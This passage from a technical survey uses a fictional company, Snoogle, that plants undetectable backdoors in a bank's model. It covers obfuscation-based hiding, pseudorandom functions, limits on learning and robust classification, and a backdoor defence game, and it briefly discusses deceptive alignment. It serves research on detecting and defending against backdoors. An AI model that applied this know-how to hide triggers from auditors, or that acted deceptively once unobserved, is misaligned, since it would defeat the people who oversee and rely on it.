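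The proof is a longer hybrid argument. Each step takes a hash value that no training example has and makes the model return a blank on every input that contains a signature on that value. If a tester could notice one of these steps, a forger could use it to find the signature one bit at a time:

1. To find bit i, the forger writes a program that returns a blank on those inputs only if bit i of the signature they contain is 1. The forger can do this without knowing the signature, because the program reads it from the input.
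2. This program computes the same function as the model either before or after the step, depending on the bit.
3. By iO, the tester reacts to the program as it would to the matching model, which reveals the bit.

For this to work, each message must have only one valid signature, so the theorem assumes unique signatures, a stronger requirement than ordinary signatures.

With 1,000 training examples, the proof uses 12-bit hashes, which have 4,096 possible values. Under any one hash function, a new input has the same hash as some training example with probability at most about 1/4. It is almost certain that no new input has such a match under every hash function. At the end of the proof, both models therefore answer 1 on the training examples and return a blank on everything else. Because they compute the same function, iO makes them indistinguishable.

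Testing the model on a little fresh data would expose this fraud, but not Snoogle's backdoor. On 20 new examples, the bad model would get every answer right only about once in a million tries. The theorem by Moitra and colleagues matters more for learning theory. Researchers have proposed formulas that use a network's weights to bound its error on new data. If the assumptions hold, no efficiently computable formula can always determine whether a network will work on new data.

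Moitra and colleagues also prove a weaker theorem without any assumption. It limits the tester to running time n^c for some fixed c and allows the company a larger polynomial running time. The correct answers come from a long table of bits that the company can compute but that looks random to the tester. In the bad model, the company replaces every entry that the training data do not reveal with a random bit. The proof covers both the case where the permanent, a relative of the determinant, is easy to compute and the case where it is hard. The guarantee holds for infinitely many values of n, but not necessarily for all large ones.

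### Without iO, or with iO only against ordinary computers

If iO turned out to be impossible, the proof that the bank cannot detect Snoogle's trigger would no longer apply. If one-way functions exist, the remaining backdoor would be much like the 2022 signature backdoor, and anyone who read the circuit could see the trigger's two checks.

The first step of the hybrid argument would also hold, because even someone who reads the stored string cannot tell whether it was generated from a seed. If honest trainers gave every model the same two checks with a random string, Snoogle's version would be white-box undetectable assuming only one-way functions. iO is needed only because honest models do not contain these checks, and honest trainers have no obvious reason to add them. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open whether something weaker than iO would be enough for their procedure.

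The theorem covers only testers with ordinary computers, so it would still hold if iO were secure only against those computers. Snoogle could choose a generator and signatures that are believed to resist quantum attacks, but a quantum computer would break the obfuscators based on pairings and could probably then recover enough of the circuit to expose the trigger. A bank that keeps its model could wait for such a computer, so the backdoor might not stay hidden permanently.

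Moitra and colleagues' theorem has another weakness against quantum computers. The unique signature scheme they cite is based on a version of the Diffie–Hellman problem, which Shor's algorithm solves. A tester who could forge these signatures could create new valid inputs and check whether the model outputs 1, without breaking the obfuscation.

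## Pseudorandom functions and the limits of learning and backdoor defence

Even if the bank cannot find a backdoor by inspecting the model, it could check each application as it arrives, or train a classifier that small changes to an application do not fool. Pseudorandom functions (PRFs) limit both defences, and machine learning in general.

### Random-looking functions with short keys

A pseudorandom function (PRF) is a family of functions F_s, one for each secret key s. Anyone who has s can compute F_s quickly. Without s, no efficient tester can tell by querying a function whether it is F_s for a random key or a truly random function, whose outputs are independent coin flips. Storing a truly random yes-or-no function on 128-bit inputs takes a table of 2¹²⁸ bits, but a PRF key can be just 128 bits long. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983), in *How to Construct Random Functions*, compared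 this to having random access to an exponentially long pad of coin flips.

They built PRFs from a pseudorandom generator G that turns n bits into 2n. Let G₀(s) and G₁(s) be the two halves of G(s), and picture a binary tree with the key at its root. Applying G to the string at any node gives the strings for its two children, G₀ on the left and G₁ on the right. To compute F_s(x), start at the root and go left for each 0 in x and right for each 1. For example,

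F_s(010) = G₀(G₁(G₀(s))).

A tree for 128-bit inputs has 2¹²⁸ leaves, but each evaluation follows a single path and calls G only 128 times. A yes-or-no function returns only one bit of the string at the leaf.

The security proof replaces the strings in the tree with truly random ones, one level at a time. A tester who makes q queries reaches at most q nodes on each level, so each replacement changes the tester's advantage by at most qε, where ε is the best advantage against G. For k-bit inputs, the total change is at most kqε, or 2⁴⁷ε for k = 128 and q = 2⁴⁰. One-way functions are enough to build G, and therefore PRFs. Conversely, the list F_s(1), F_s(2), … is the output of a pseudorandom generator, so PRFs exist exactly when one-way functions do.

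### Why nobody can learn a pseudorandom function

In 1984 Leslie Valiant defined efficient learning of a class of functions, in a model now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner receives examples drawn from an unknown distribution and labelled by an unknown function in the class. It must produce, in polynomial time and with high probability, a rule whose error is as small as required.

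No efficient algorithm can learn a class that contains a PRF, even if it can choose its queries. Bogdanov and Rosen prove this in *Pseudorandom Functions*. Suppose a learner makes t queries to F_s and then predicts its value on a random input with probability 1/2 + ε. A tester with access to an unknown function can run the learner, pick a random input x, and compare the learner's prediction with the function's value at x. If the function is F_s, the two agree with probability 1/2 + ε. If the function is truly random, they agree with probability 1/2 unless the learner has already queried x, which happens with probability at most t/2ᵏ. The tester's advantage is therefore at least ε − t/2ᵏ. For k = 128 and t = 2⁴⁰, the second term is only 2⁻⁸⁸, so even a learner with 51% accuracy would break the PRF.

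The obstacle to learning a pseudorandom function is computation, not lack of data. With a 128-bit key and 200 random examples, the chance that at least one wrong key fits them all is about 2⁻⁷², if wrong keys behave like random functions. A learner with unlimited time could find the right key by trying every one.

If one-way functions exist, polynomial-size circuits can compute PRFs, so no efficient algorithm can learn all such circuits. Proofs for simpler classes need stronger assumptions. If LWE is hard, constant-depth threshold circuits can also compute PRFs. These circuits are neural networks with a fixed number of layers and on-off units.

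Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, used public-key encryption instead. Anyone with the public key can produce unlimited labelled examples by encrypting random bits. A learner that can use these examples to predict the bit inside a new ciphertext has broken the encryption. The result holds whatever form the learner's rule takes. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, by Angluin and Michael Kharitonov, showed that choosing queries does not help a learner with Boolean formulas or constant-depth threshold circuits if any one of three problems related to factoring is hard.

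These theorems concern the hardest functions in each class, so they do not show that the functions people want networks to learn are hard. They also imply that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class, the class contains no PRF. For example, efficient algorithms can learn linear threshold functions from random examples, so linear threshold functions cannot compute a PRF.

Hardness of learning also explains why the attack failed in Kaneko's poisoning experiments. The trigger rule came from learning with rounding, a variant of LWE that rounds the answers instead of adding random errors.

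### Tasks with no efficient robust learner

A classifier is robust to changes of size r if, for at least 99% of inputs, it gives the right answer everywhere within distance r. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, asked whether computational hardness could explain why trained classifiers are not robust. They first proved that if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited time can find one from relatively few examples, since the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. A shortage of data is therefore a less likely explanation for the lack of robustness.

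They then described a task that is easy to learn in the ordinary sense but that statistical-query algorithms cannot learn robustly without exponentially many queries. The two classes differ only in a random low-dimensional part of otherwise Gaussian data. The proof needs no hardness assumption, but it covers only statistical-query algorithms. Bubeck and colleagues argued that an efficient algorithm of another kind would be a remarkable breakthrough, because the only known problems that were hard for statistical-query algorithms but easy for others involved linear equations over finite fields. The LLL attack on almost noiseless Gaussian pancakes has since added an exception with real numbers, which weakens their argument.

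*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaced the restriction on algorithms with a hardness assumption. Its classification task is to distinguish random strings from outputs of the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which works modulo the product N of two secret primes. Each output contains a number modulo N and one bit from each of that number's successive square roots. Anyone who knows the primes can compute the roots and check the bits, but the output looks random to everyone else under the quadratic residuosity assumption that no efficient algorithm can tell squares modulo N from certain non-squares. Factoring N would break this assumption, so the assumption fails against quantum computers.

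No efficient learner could determine the labels from these strings alone, so the construction makes ordinary learning easy by adding a coordinate that contains the correct label. An ordinary learner reads this coordinate, but an attacker can overwrite it and leave the learner guessing.

*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) found a flaw in the claim that the secret primes give an efficient robust classifier. The classifier needs the exact number, so if an attacker changes a few bits, it has to try every possible correction. For a 2,048-bit number, there are about 1.4 billion ways to change three bits and about 2⁸⁸ ways to change ten. The known efficient classifier therefore tolerates only a constant number of changes.

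Degwekar and colleagues point out that an error-correcting code repairs this, and they also give a task that needs only one-way functions. An input with label b has the form

(b, Encode(x, F_s(x) ⊕ b)),

where x is random, the symbol ⊕ means that the bit F_s(x) is flipped if b = 1, and Encode is an error-correcting code. A classifier that knows s can ignore the first bit, decode the rest and compare the result with F_s(x). If the code has m bits, this works after up to m/8 changes. A learner without s can read the label from the first bit, but once an attacker sets that bit to 0, the learner has to predict a PRF on a new input. For a code of 8,000 bits, the key holder can therefore tolerate 1,000 changes, while every efficient learner fails after one.

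A third task by Degwekar and colleagues, based on LWE, has no label coordinate. The inputs are vectors of m numbers modulo q. Inputs in one class have the form sA, where A is a fixed matrix and s is a random vector. Inputs in the other class have the same form, with q/2 added to every entry. Gaussian elimination separates the classes perfectly, but if an attacker adds small random errors, the learner has to solve LWE.

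A robust classifier still exists, because whoever chose A could have chosen it together with a trapdoor. The trapdoor is a matrix T of zeros and ones for which AT is zero modulo q. Multiplying a perturbed input by T cancels sA and leaves only sums of the errors, which stay small. In dimension n = 1,024, the paper's formulas give q = 2³⁰ and m = 32,768, and the trapdoor tolerates changes of up to 8,192 in every coordinate. Regev's reduction already applies to random errors with a standard deviation of about 26.

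Degwekar and colleagues also show that for some tasks a robust classifier exists but no efficient classifier is robust. They replace F_s with a function that no efficient algorithm can compute better than by guessing. A random function has this property, so the result needs no assumption, but then no efficient process can generate the data. With a one-way permutation instead, the data can be generated efficiently.

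| Task | Assumption | Changes that a robust classifier tolerates | How an ordinary learner succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden subspace | None, but statistical-query learners only | Much larger than those that defeat the learner | Reads the label |
| Blum–Blum–Shub outputs | Quadratic residuosity | A constant number of bits, if the classifier must be efficient | Reads the label |
| Encoded PRF values | One-way functions | An eighth of the bits | Reads the label |
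| Shifted lattice points | LWE | Up to q/4m in every coordinate | Gaussian elimination |
| Encoded values of a random function | None | An eighth of the bits, but not efficiently | Reads the label |

The label coordinate makes most of these tasks very artificial. It is like a diagnosis printed in the corner of an X-ray. A model that relies on the corner is fragile, but it is a poor comparison for real classifiers, which learn a great deal from the rest of the image. In the PRF task, an efficient learner can use only the label coordinate. Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge that the task's difficulty comes from the PRF and not from the attacker's changes.

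The LWE task is a better model of fragility, since the same data are easy to learn from without noise and hard to learn from with it, but image classifiers do not work by exact linear algebra modulo q. The theorems prove that efficient ordinary learning does not guarantee efficient robust learning, but they give little reason to think that this gap explains why image classifiers are fragile.

### Robustness failures that would yield cryptography

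Degwekar and colleagues argue that natural tasks are not like this. Suppose that a robust classifier exists for some task, but that one efficient attacker P defeats every efficiently learned classifier. Apply P to random inputs from each class. The resulting distributions are statistically far apart, because the robust classifier can still separate them. But no efficient algorithm can separate them, because that algorithm would then be a learned classifier that withstands P. By an old theorem, any such pair of distributions yields a one-way function if an efficient process can sample them.

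Some tasks would also give a form of public-key encryption. To send a bit, the sender draws an input from the class for that bit and applies P, and the receiver decrypts with the robust classifier. This requires that anyone can generate new inputs and that someone can create the task together with its robust classifier. The LWE task meets both conditions, but a natural task might meet neither.

Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising if cryptography emerged from classifying images. They conclude, optimistically, that if a natural task has a robust classifier, there is probably an efficient algorithm for finding one that researchers have not yet discovered.

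That conclusion depends on a strict definition of failure, in which the same attacker must defeat every learned classifier. Typical attacks on neural networks instead use the gradients of the particular network under attack. If the attacker may adapt to the classifier, Degwekar and colleagues do not know how to obtain a one-way function. Robust learning on natural images could therefore be hard against the adaptive attackers that matter to a bank, without that hardness yielding any cryptography.

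### A game about catching the trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a defender who examines an input as well as a model. For the bank, this means asking whether a particular application is activating a backdoor. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an honest function f from a class that both sides know.
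2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender has to say which.

The defender can read the whole function and draw random inputs from D. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

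The order of the steps matters because the attacker could exploit knowing x* before choosing f. Consider the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one input, with D uniform. The attacker could choose an f that outputs 1 only at x*, and then an f* that outputs 1 only at some other random point, in effect removing a backdoor instead of adding one. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function with one special point and an unrelated random input, and could only guess which function it had.

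This attacker is weaker than Snoogle in one respect, because Snoogle's key works on any application, while this attacker needs only one trigger and cannot choose it. But the trigger comes from the ordinary distribution, so it cannot be detected from the input alone.

### Defenders with unlimited time

Without a limit on computation, the outcome depends almost entirely on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. It is 3 for straight lines that divide a plane, because lines can produce all eight labellings of three points at the corners of a triangle, but cannot produce all sixteen labellings of any four points.

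For a class of VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is the larger of 1/2 and 1 − dε, up to a constant factor in front of dε. An example with d = 100 and ε = 1/100 shows why a large d helps the attacker. The attacker makes D uniform over 100 points that the class can label in every way, chooses the labels of f at random, and flips the label at x*. The labels after the flip are as random as the originals, so the defender can do no better than guess.

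When ε is much smaller than 1/d, the defender can use a learning algorithm. The defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the function it received, and the algorithm uses them to predict the label of the suspicious input. A sample of this size has at most a 1/5 chance of including any input on which the attacker changed the function's output. The defender repeats the procedure with fresh samples and rejects the suspicious input if most predictions disagree with the function's output.

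The proof bounds the probability of a wrong verdict by about 15dε, where d is the VC dimension. For d = 100 and ε = 1/100,000, that is 1.5%. For d = 1,000,000, the bound is better than a coin toss only if ε is below about 1 in 30 million. Large neural networks can have VC dimensions far above 1,000,000, so the theorem protects them only against extremely narrow backdoors. The prediction method in the proof also takes exponential time.

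### When learning gives an efficient defence

Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time defender can reach any confidence 1 − δ once ε is below one over some polynomial in n and 1/δ, where n is the number of input bits. Every efficiently PAC-learnable class is efficiently defendable, and the proof needs no hardness assumption. The defender uses the same voting procedure, with the PAC learner making the predictions. For 99% confidence, the defender in the proof uses a learner with an error of at most 1/1,200 and takes 922 votes. Because ε is small, the learner's examples rarely include an altered input, so the learner usually learns the honest function even if the defender holds the backdoored one.

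This defender, unlike Kaneko's, needs no labelled triggers, because it checks a single input and gets all its labels from the suspect function.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, a concurrent paper by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, studies defence without detection. As Christiano and colleagues describe it, the defender produces its own reliable label by querying a possibly backdoored model. The paper gives efficient ways to do this for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial.

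### When defence is easier than learning

A class of functions can be defendable without being learnable. For example, no efficient algorithm can learn a class of 2ⁿ functions whose values come from separate entries of a huge random table, but any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore has no f* close enough to f, so the defender wins automatically.

Christiano and colleagues prove this in the random oracle model, where every algorithm can look up values of the same truly random function. They conjecture that one-way functions are enough to obtain such a class without the oracle, using a PRF in place of the random function. This is difficult to prove because the definition of a PRF allows two keys to give almost the same function.

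A small change to the example makes the defence less trivial. Each function in the new class is one of the old functions with a single stored exception, an input whose output the attacker may set. The attacker can now always insert a backdoor, and the defender detects it by reading the code and checking whether the suspicious input is the stored exception.

Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. When inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to count the bits the tree reads on the suspicious input and reject the input if there are too many.

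Suppose f and f* each have at most 1,000 leaves and ε = 2⁻⁴⁰. If x* reaches a leaf at depth a in f and depth b in f*, at most a + b input bits determine both answers. The trees then disagree on every input that shares those bits with x*, which is at least a fraction 2^(−a−b) of all inputs. So a + b is at least 40, and at least one of the leaves has depth 20 or more. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in f with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. If the defender rejects at depth 20 or more, each kind of error has probability at most about 0.1%.

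This defence takes no longer than evaluating the tree once and uses no examples. Christiano and colleagues call it mechanistic because it looks at how the function computes its output. The idea does not extend easily to Boolean formulas. They give a formula with a backdoor at a single input in which every gate still receives every combination of input values with probability at least 1/8, so looking for unusual activity at individual gates would fail.

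### Why general circuits have no efficient defence

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. The proof uses a puncturable PRF. Given a key K and an input x*, anyone can compute a punctured key that gives the right value of F_K everywhere except at x*. F_K(x*) is computationally indistinguishable from a random bit to someone who has only the punctured key.

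The tree construction already provides this, so one-way functions are enough for puncturable PRFs too. Puncturing the key at 010 means removing the path from the root to that leaf and publishing the strings at the nodes just beside the path, which are 1, 00 and 011. These strings determine every leaf except 010. For 128-bit inputs and 128-bit strings, the punctured key contains 128 strings and takes up 2 kilobytes.

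The attacker makes D uniform and delivers one of two obfuscated programs. The honest f is an obfuscation of a program that computes F_K with the ordinary key. The backdoored f* contains the key punctured at x*, and at x* it outputs the opposite of F_K(x*), which is written into the code. The two programs differ on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs. The proof goes from one to the other through an intermediate program:

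1. **Keep f, but give the defender x* instead of a fresh random input.** The attacker chose f before chance drew x*, so both inputs have the same distribution and nothing changes.
2. **Replace the ordinary key with the punctured key and the correct value at x*.** The program still computes the same function, so iO hides the replacement, provided that the attacker pads both programs to the same size.
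3. **Flip the stored value at x*.** If the defender noticed this, a solver could use the defender to tell F_K(x*) from a coin flip with only the punctured key, which contradicts the security of the puncturable PRF.

An efficient defender's chance of winning therefore exceeds 1/2 by at most a negligible amount. Without iO, the defender could look for x* in the code, as in the class with a stored exception. Some hardness assumption is also necessary, because if P equalled NP, an efficient algorithm could find a small circuit to fit any set of examples, so circuits would be learnable and therefore defendable.

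### What survives without iO

If iO turned out to be impossible, this proof would fail, and it would again be an open question whether general circuits are efficiently defendable. The hardness of learning circuits would not settle that question, because defence can be easier than learning.

A weaker limit on defence needs only one-way functions. Suppose the defender can query the function but cannot read its code, and the attacker uses a PRF without obfuscating it. If the attacker used a truly random function instead, flipping its value at a random x* would give a function with the same distribution, and the defender could only guess whether the value had been flipped. With a PRF, an efficient defender can therefore do at most negligibly better than guessing. The limits on learning circuits and on the robustness task with encoded PRF values also need only one-way functions.

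Christiano and colleagues leave open whether Boolean formulas, or equivalently circuits of logarithmic depth, are efficiently defendable. Earlier work shows that these circuits are hard to learn if computing cube roots modulo a product of two secret primes is hard, but this does not settle whether they can be defended.

The theorem about circuits also assumes that the attacker writes the function directly. Christiano and colleagues note that an ordinary training run is unlikely to produce an obfuscated PRF. They are motivated by a different danger, deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training and badly when it recognizes that training is over.

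They regard the game as an imperfect model of that danger, because the danger involves no randomly chosen trigger and the deception may have come from the same kind of learning that the defender relies on. But a developer has information that the defender in the game lacks, including the training data and the record of the training process. In the proof about circuits, similar information would be enough to detect the backdoor, since a defender with the original key K could compute F_K(x*) and see that the program gives the opposite answer.

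## How the assumptions depend on one another and what a break of each would remove

Some of the hardness assumptions behind the theorems imply others, and some have no known connection. An algorithm that refuted one would therefore remove some theorems but not others. The weakest cryptographic assumption is that one-way functions exist, which all the others except iO imply.

### Five possible worlds

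Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) describes five worlds we might live in. It illustrates them with Professor Grouse, a fictional version of the teacher who told the young Gauss to add the numbers from 1 to 100. Grouse wants revenge, so he looks for a problem that Gauss cannot solve but whose answer he can show the class afterwards.

- In Algorithmica, P equals NP, or something equally useful holds. Gauss can solve any problem whose answer Grouse can check.
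- In Heuristica, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day.
- In Pessiland, some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist. Grouse can easily pose problems that defeat Gauss, but he can't solve them either.
- In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not. Grouse can pick x, compute f(x) and ask Gauss for an input that gives this value.
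- In Cryptomania, public-key encryption exists too. Grouse and his favourite pupil can talk in front of Gauss and settle on a problem that only the two of them can solve.

Like Grouse, Snoogle needs a hard problem whose solution it knows, because it has to put the problem into the model and keep the solution as its key. Computational Complexity's *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004) defines Pessiland as the world where people can create hard problems but not hard problems with known solutions. Average-case hardness alone is therefore not enough for Snoogle.

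The limits on learning would also mostly disappear in Pessiland. Impagliazzo reports that he and Leonid Levin found a way to use a general-purpose inverter to learn how an unknown algorithm behaves from examples of its inputs and outputs. The method takes polynomial time on average, so no function could be pseudorandom.

### Implications that are proved, ruled out or unknown

| If | then | Status |
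|---|---|---|
| Worst-case lattice problems are hard | LWE is hard | Proved, by a quantum reduction or a classical one that loses dimension |
| LWE is hard | CLWE is hard | Proved, with a converse for discrete secrets |
| LWE is hard | Public-key encryption and one-way functions exist | Proved |
| Planted clique is hard | One-way functions exist and sparse PCA is hard | Proved |
| One-way functions exist | Pseudorandom functions and signatures exist | Proved, with converses |
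| iO and one-way functions exist | Public-key encryption exists | Proved |
| iO exists | One-way functions exist | False if P = NP, proved if NP is hard enough in the worst case |
| One-way functions exist | Public-key encryption exists, or LWE or planted clique is hard | Ruled out for black-box proofs |
| P ≠ NP | One-way functions exist | Unknown, and probably out of reach of the simplest reductions |
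| Planted clique is hard | Public-key encryption exists | Unknown without a second assumption |
| LWE is hard | iO exists | Unknown |
| LWE is hard | Planted clique is hard, or the reverse | Unknown |

LWE gives a one-way function directly. The function takes a matrix A, a secret s and small errors e, and returns A together with As + e modulo q. With enough equations only one secret fits, so anyone who inverts the function has solved LWE.

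Cryptographers usually begin by converting a one-way function into a more structured tool. *Computational Entropy* (2019) names three such tools: pseudorandom generators, universal one-way hash functions, and commitments that hide their contents even from an adversary with unlimited computing power. The tree construction of Goldreich and colleagues turns a pseudorandom generator into pseudorandom functions, and universal one-way hash functions can be used to build signatures.

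Going from one-way functions to public-key encryption is much harder. In 1989 Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich imagined a world in which everybody has unlimited computing power but can learn about one random function f only by looking up its values. Inverting f takes an enormous number of lookups, so f is one-way. But if two strangers make n lookups each and agree on a secret in public, an eavesdropper can learn it by looking up the inputs that both of them are likely to have used. Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody later showed that about n² lookups are enough. Public-key encryption is therefore impossible in this world. Any construction of it that used a one-way function only as a black box would work there, so no such construction exists.

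The same world shows that no black-box proof can derive the hardness of LWE or planted clique from one-way functions. Both problems are easy for someone with unlimited computing power, and solving them reveals nothing about f, so a proof would have to use the code of the one-way function. Impagliazzo cautions that such imaginary worlds are far from definitive, because some proofs do use code.

Assuming a widely held conjecture in complexity theory, Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan ruled out a different kind of proof for the step from P ≠ NP to one-way functions. They showed that a reduction that fixes all its queries in advance cannot turn the worst-case hardness of an NP-complete problem into average-case hardness in NP. Lattice problems avoid this obstacle because they are probably not NP-hard at the approximation factors that cryptography uses.

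iO doesn't fit neatly into the five worlds, since it exists even in Algorithmica. Cryptographers sometimes call a world with both iO and one-way functions "Obfustopia" and treat it as a sixth world beyond Cryptomania. Results on the limits of prompt filters, which screen the requests that people send to a language model, rest on a further assumption, that time-lock puzzles exist.

### Why computational hiding needs one-way functions

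A pseudorandom generator produces strings that are statistically far from random but computationally indistinguishable from random. Goldreich (1990), in *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability*, proved a converse. Suppose that two distributions meet three conditions:

- An efficient algorithm can sample from each of them.
- Their total variation distance is at least 1/nᶜ for some constant c.
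- Every efficient distinguisher has a negligible advantage.

Then pseudorandom generators exist, and so do one-way functions. The proof has three steps:

1. **Enlarge the distance.** Take n^(2c+1) independent samples from the same distribution. If n is 100 and the distance is 0.1, for example, this means 10,000 samples. The distance between the two kinds of batch is then almost 1, but an efficient distinguisher's advantage is still negligible, since each extra sample adds only a negligible amount.
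2. **Add a label.** Choose one of the distributions by a coin toss and draw a batch from it. In one version, label the batch 0 or 1 according to its distribution. In the other, replace the label with a fresh coin flip. No efficient tester can tell the two versions apart. Yet the true label is almost completely determined by the batch, so the version with random labels contains nearly one more bit of entropy.
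3. **Extract pseudorandom bits.** The correctly labelled batches look as if they have more entropy than they do. A hashing method by Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby turns this difference into a generator whose output is longer than its seed.

The reverse form of the argument is more useful to the bank. If one-way functions did not exist, the bank could build a universal auditor. Let U be the function that takes a coin toss and a string of random bits, runs Train on heads and Backdoor on tails, and returns the finished model. The auditor repeatedly picks a random input that U maps to Snoogle's model and records its coin toss. The more frequent result gives the model's more likely origin, and no tester can do better than that guess, even with unlimited time.

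An ordinary inverter might always return the same input, but the auditor needs random ones. Impagliazzo and Luby proved in 1989 that, without one-way functions, an efficient algorithm can find nearly random inputs, at least for infinitely many input sizes. So if testers with unlimited time can beat every efficient tester by at least one over some polynomial, one-way functions exist. Every white-box backdoor whose secrecy is only computational therefore needs one-way functions. For example, the theorem about obfuscated networks could not drop one-way functions and assume only iO.

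The argument requires that Train, Backdoor and the process that generates the data are efficient, and that the auditor can read the weights. The checksum backdoor needs no one-way function because its tester sees only answers to queries and has no model to invert.

The universal auditor also covers planted clique, which fails Goldreich's third condition because counting edges gives a small but non-negligible advantage. A search with unlimited computing time would almost always detect a planted clique larger than those that occur by chance. If no efficient test comes close to that accuracy, one-way functions exist.

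### Why statistical hiding still needs them for power

The universal auditor would help little against the statistically undetectable backdoor, because summing the squared weights already works almost as well as any test with unlimited time. The proof of secrecy assumes no limit on the tester's computing power, so it would hold even if P equalled NP.

Cryptographers have long used similar constructions based on algebra. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of Torben Pedersen's hash function. Every instance of this function has the same number of solutions, so planting a solution leaves no statistical trace.

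Statistical hiding does not stop other people from finding a key. If one-way functions did not exist, an attacker could find random bits from which Backdoor would produce the delivered model. Running Backdoor on those bits gives a key, possibly different from Snoogle's, that works on the same model. So any backdoor meant to give its holder an ability that readers of the weights lack needs one-way functions, however well Snoogle hides the tampering.

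### The results side by side

In the table, a "vanishing" advantage tends to zero but can be larger than one over a polynomial. "Power" means that people without the key cannot do what its holder can.

| Result | Assumption | What the assumption protects | Tester's advantage | Quantum resistance | Left after a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum backdoor | None | Nothing | Negligible for feasible numbers of queries | Yes | Not applicable |
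| Signature backdoor | One-way functions | Power and non-replicability | Negligible with queries only | Yes, with a suitable scheme | Secrecy from testers who only query |
| Fourier-feature backdoor | Worst-case lattice problems, through CLWE | Secrecy | Negligible | Plausible | A working key without proven secrecy |
| Statistically undetectable backdoor | Worst-case lattice problems | Power | Vanishing, even with unlimited time | Plausible | Secrecy |
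| ReLU backdoor | Planted clique, through sparse PCA | Secrecy | Vanishing | Plausible | A working key without proven secrecy |
| Backdoor in obfuscated networks | iO and one-way functions | Secrecy, power and non-replicability | Negligible | Not with pairings | Without iO, a trigger that readers can see |
| Model that fits only its training data | iO and unique signatures | Secrecy | At most a constant | Not with the known constructions | A weaker theorem with no assumption |
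| No efficient learner for circuits | One-way functions | Secrecy of the function | Negligible | Plausible | Nothing |
| No efficient defence for circuits | iO and one-way functions | Secrecy of the changed output | Negligible | Not with pairings | Without iO, a limit on defenders who only query |

The obfuscation construction is the only white-box backdoor in the table with both a negligible advantage and proven power, and it needs the strongest assumptions. Even if the planted clique conjecture is true, the ReLU backdoor cannot meet Goldwasser and colleagues' definition of undetectability, which requires a negligible advantage.

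### A quantum computer that runs Shor's algorithm

Impagliazzo wrote in 1995 that every public-key system then believed secure depended on factoring or discrete logarithms, and he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". A decade later, LWE provided another foundation. Shor's algorithm solves both of the older problems and would break the systems based on them, but if LWE is hard for quantum computers, we would still be in Cryptomania.

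The results that use iO would be weakened most, because they would have to rely on the less reliable lattice constructions. The theorems would remain true as conditional statements, but there would be little evidence that anyone could build the obfuscator they require.

A quantum computer would not weaken the Fourier-feature theorem, because the theorem already assumes hardness against quantum algorithms. Its reduction gives the auditor an ordinary description of a network and reads the auditor's verdict, so it also works when the auditor has a quantum computer. The signature backdoor would survive if Snoogle used hash-based signatures, but it would lose its power and non-replicability if Snoogle used RSA or elliptic-curve signatures.

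Even the checksum would be somewhat weaker if a tester could submit many applications in superposition, because Grover's search algorithm would find a trigger in about 2⁶⁴ queries instead of 2¹²⁸ when n = 128. Snoogle could raise the number of queries back to about 2¹²⁸ by doubling n.

### A polynomial algorithm for planted clique

The effect of a planted clique algorithm would depend on the size of the cliques it could find. If it found only fairly large ones, very sparse PCA could still be hard. The public-key encryption of Ghosal and colleagues could also remain secure, even if only cliques of about n^(1/1000) vertices were still hard to find. If the algorithm found cliques of size n^ε for every fixed ε > 0, the planted clique assumption would no longer support either one.

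The proof that the ReLU backdoor is secret would then fail. The bank would not automatically have a detector, but one would probably follow soon, because the known methods for the two problems are so similar. Counting all the edges of a graph corresponds to summing all the squared weights, and comparing how many edges each vertex has corresponds to comparing the variances of coordinates. Both problems also have tests based on the largest eigenvalue.

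No other result in the table depends on planted clique. But an algorithm that broke this assumption would probably have to get around the known lower bounds for sum-of-squares methods and low-degree polynomials. Ghosal and colleagues cite the same kinds of lower bounds as evidence that sparse noisy linear equations are hard to solve. The newest construction of iO assumes that a version of that problem is hard, so such an algorithm should also lower confidence in iO, though no reduction connects iO to planted clique.

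### A polynomial algorithm for LWE

By Regev's reduction, an efficient LWE algorithm would contradict the hypothesis of the Fourier-feature theorem, which could then no longer guarantee secrecy.

The bank would still need more work to detect the tampering. Gupte and colleagues show how to solve CLWE with an LWE algorithm, but only for secrets with discrete coordinates, and Snoogle's key is a random direction with real coordinates. CLWE samples also come with labels, while the first layer of the network contains only vectors. These differences probably would not protect Snoogle for long. LLL already finds the hidden direction when the noise is exponentially small, and an algorithm that found much shorter lattice vectors could probably tolerate more noise.

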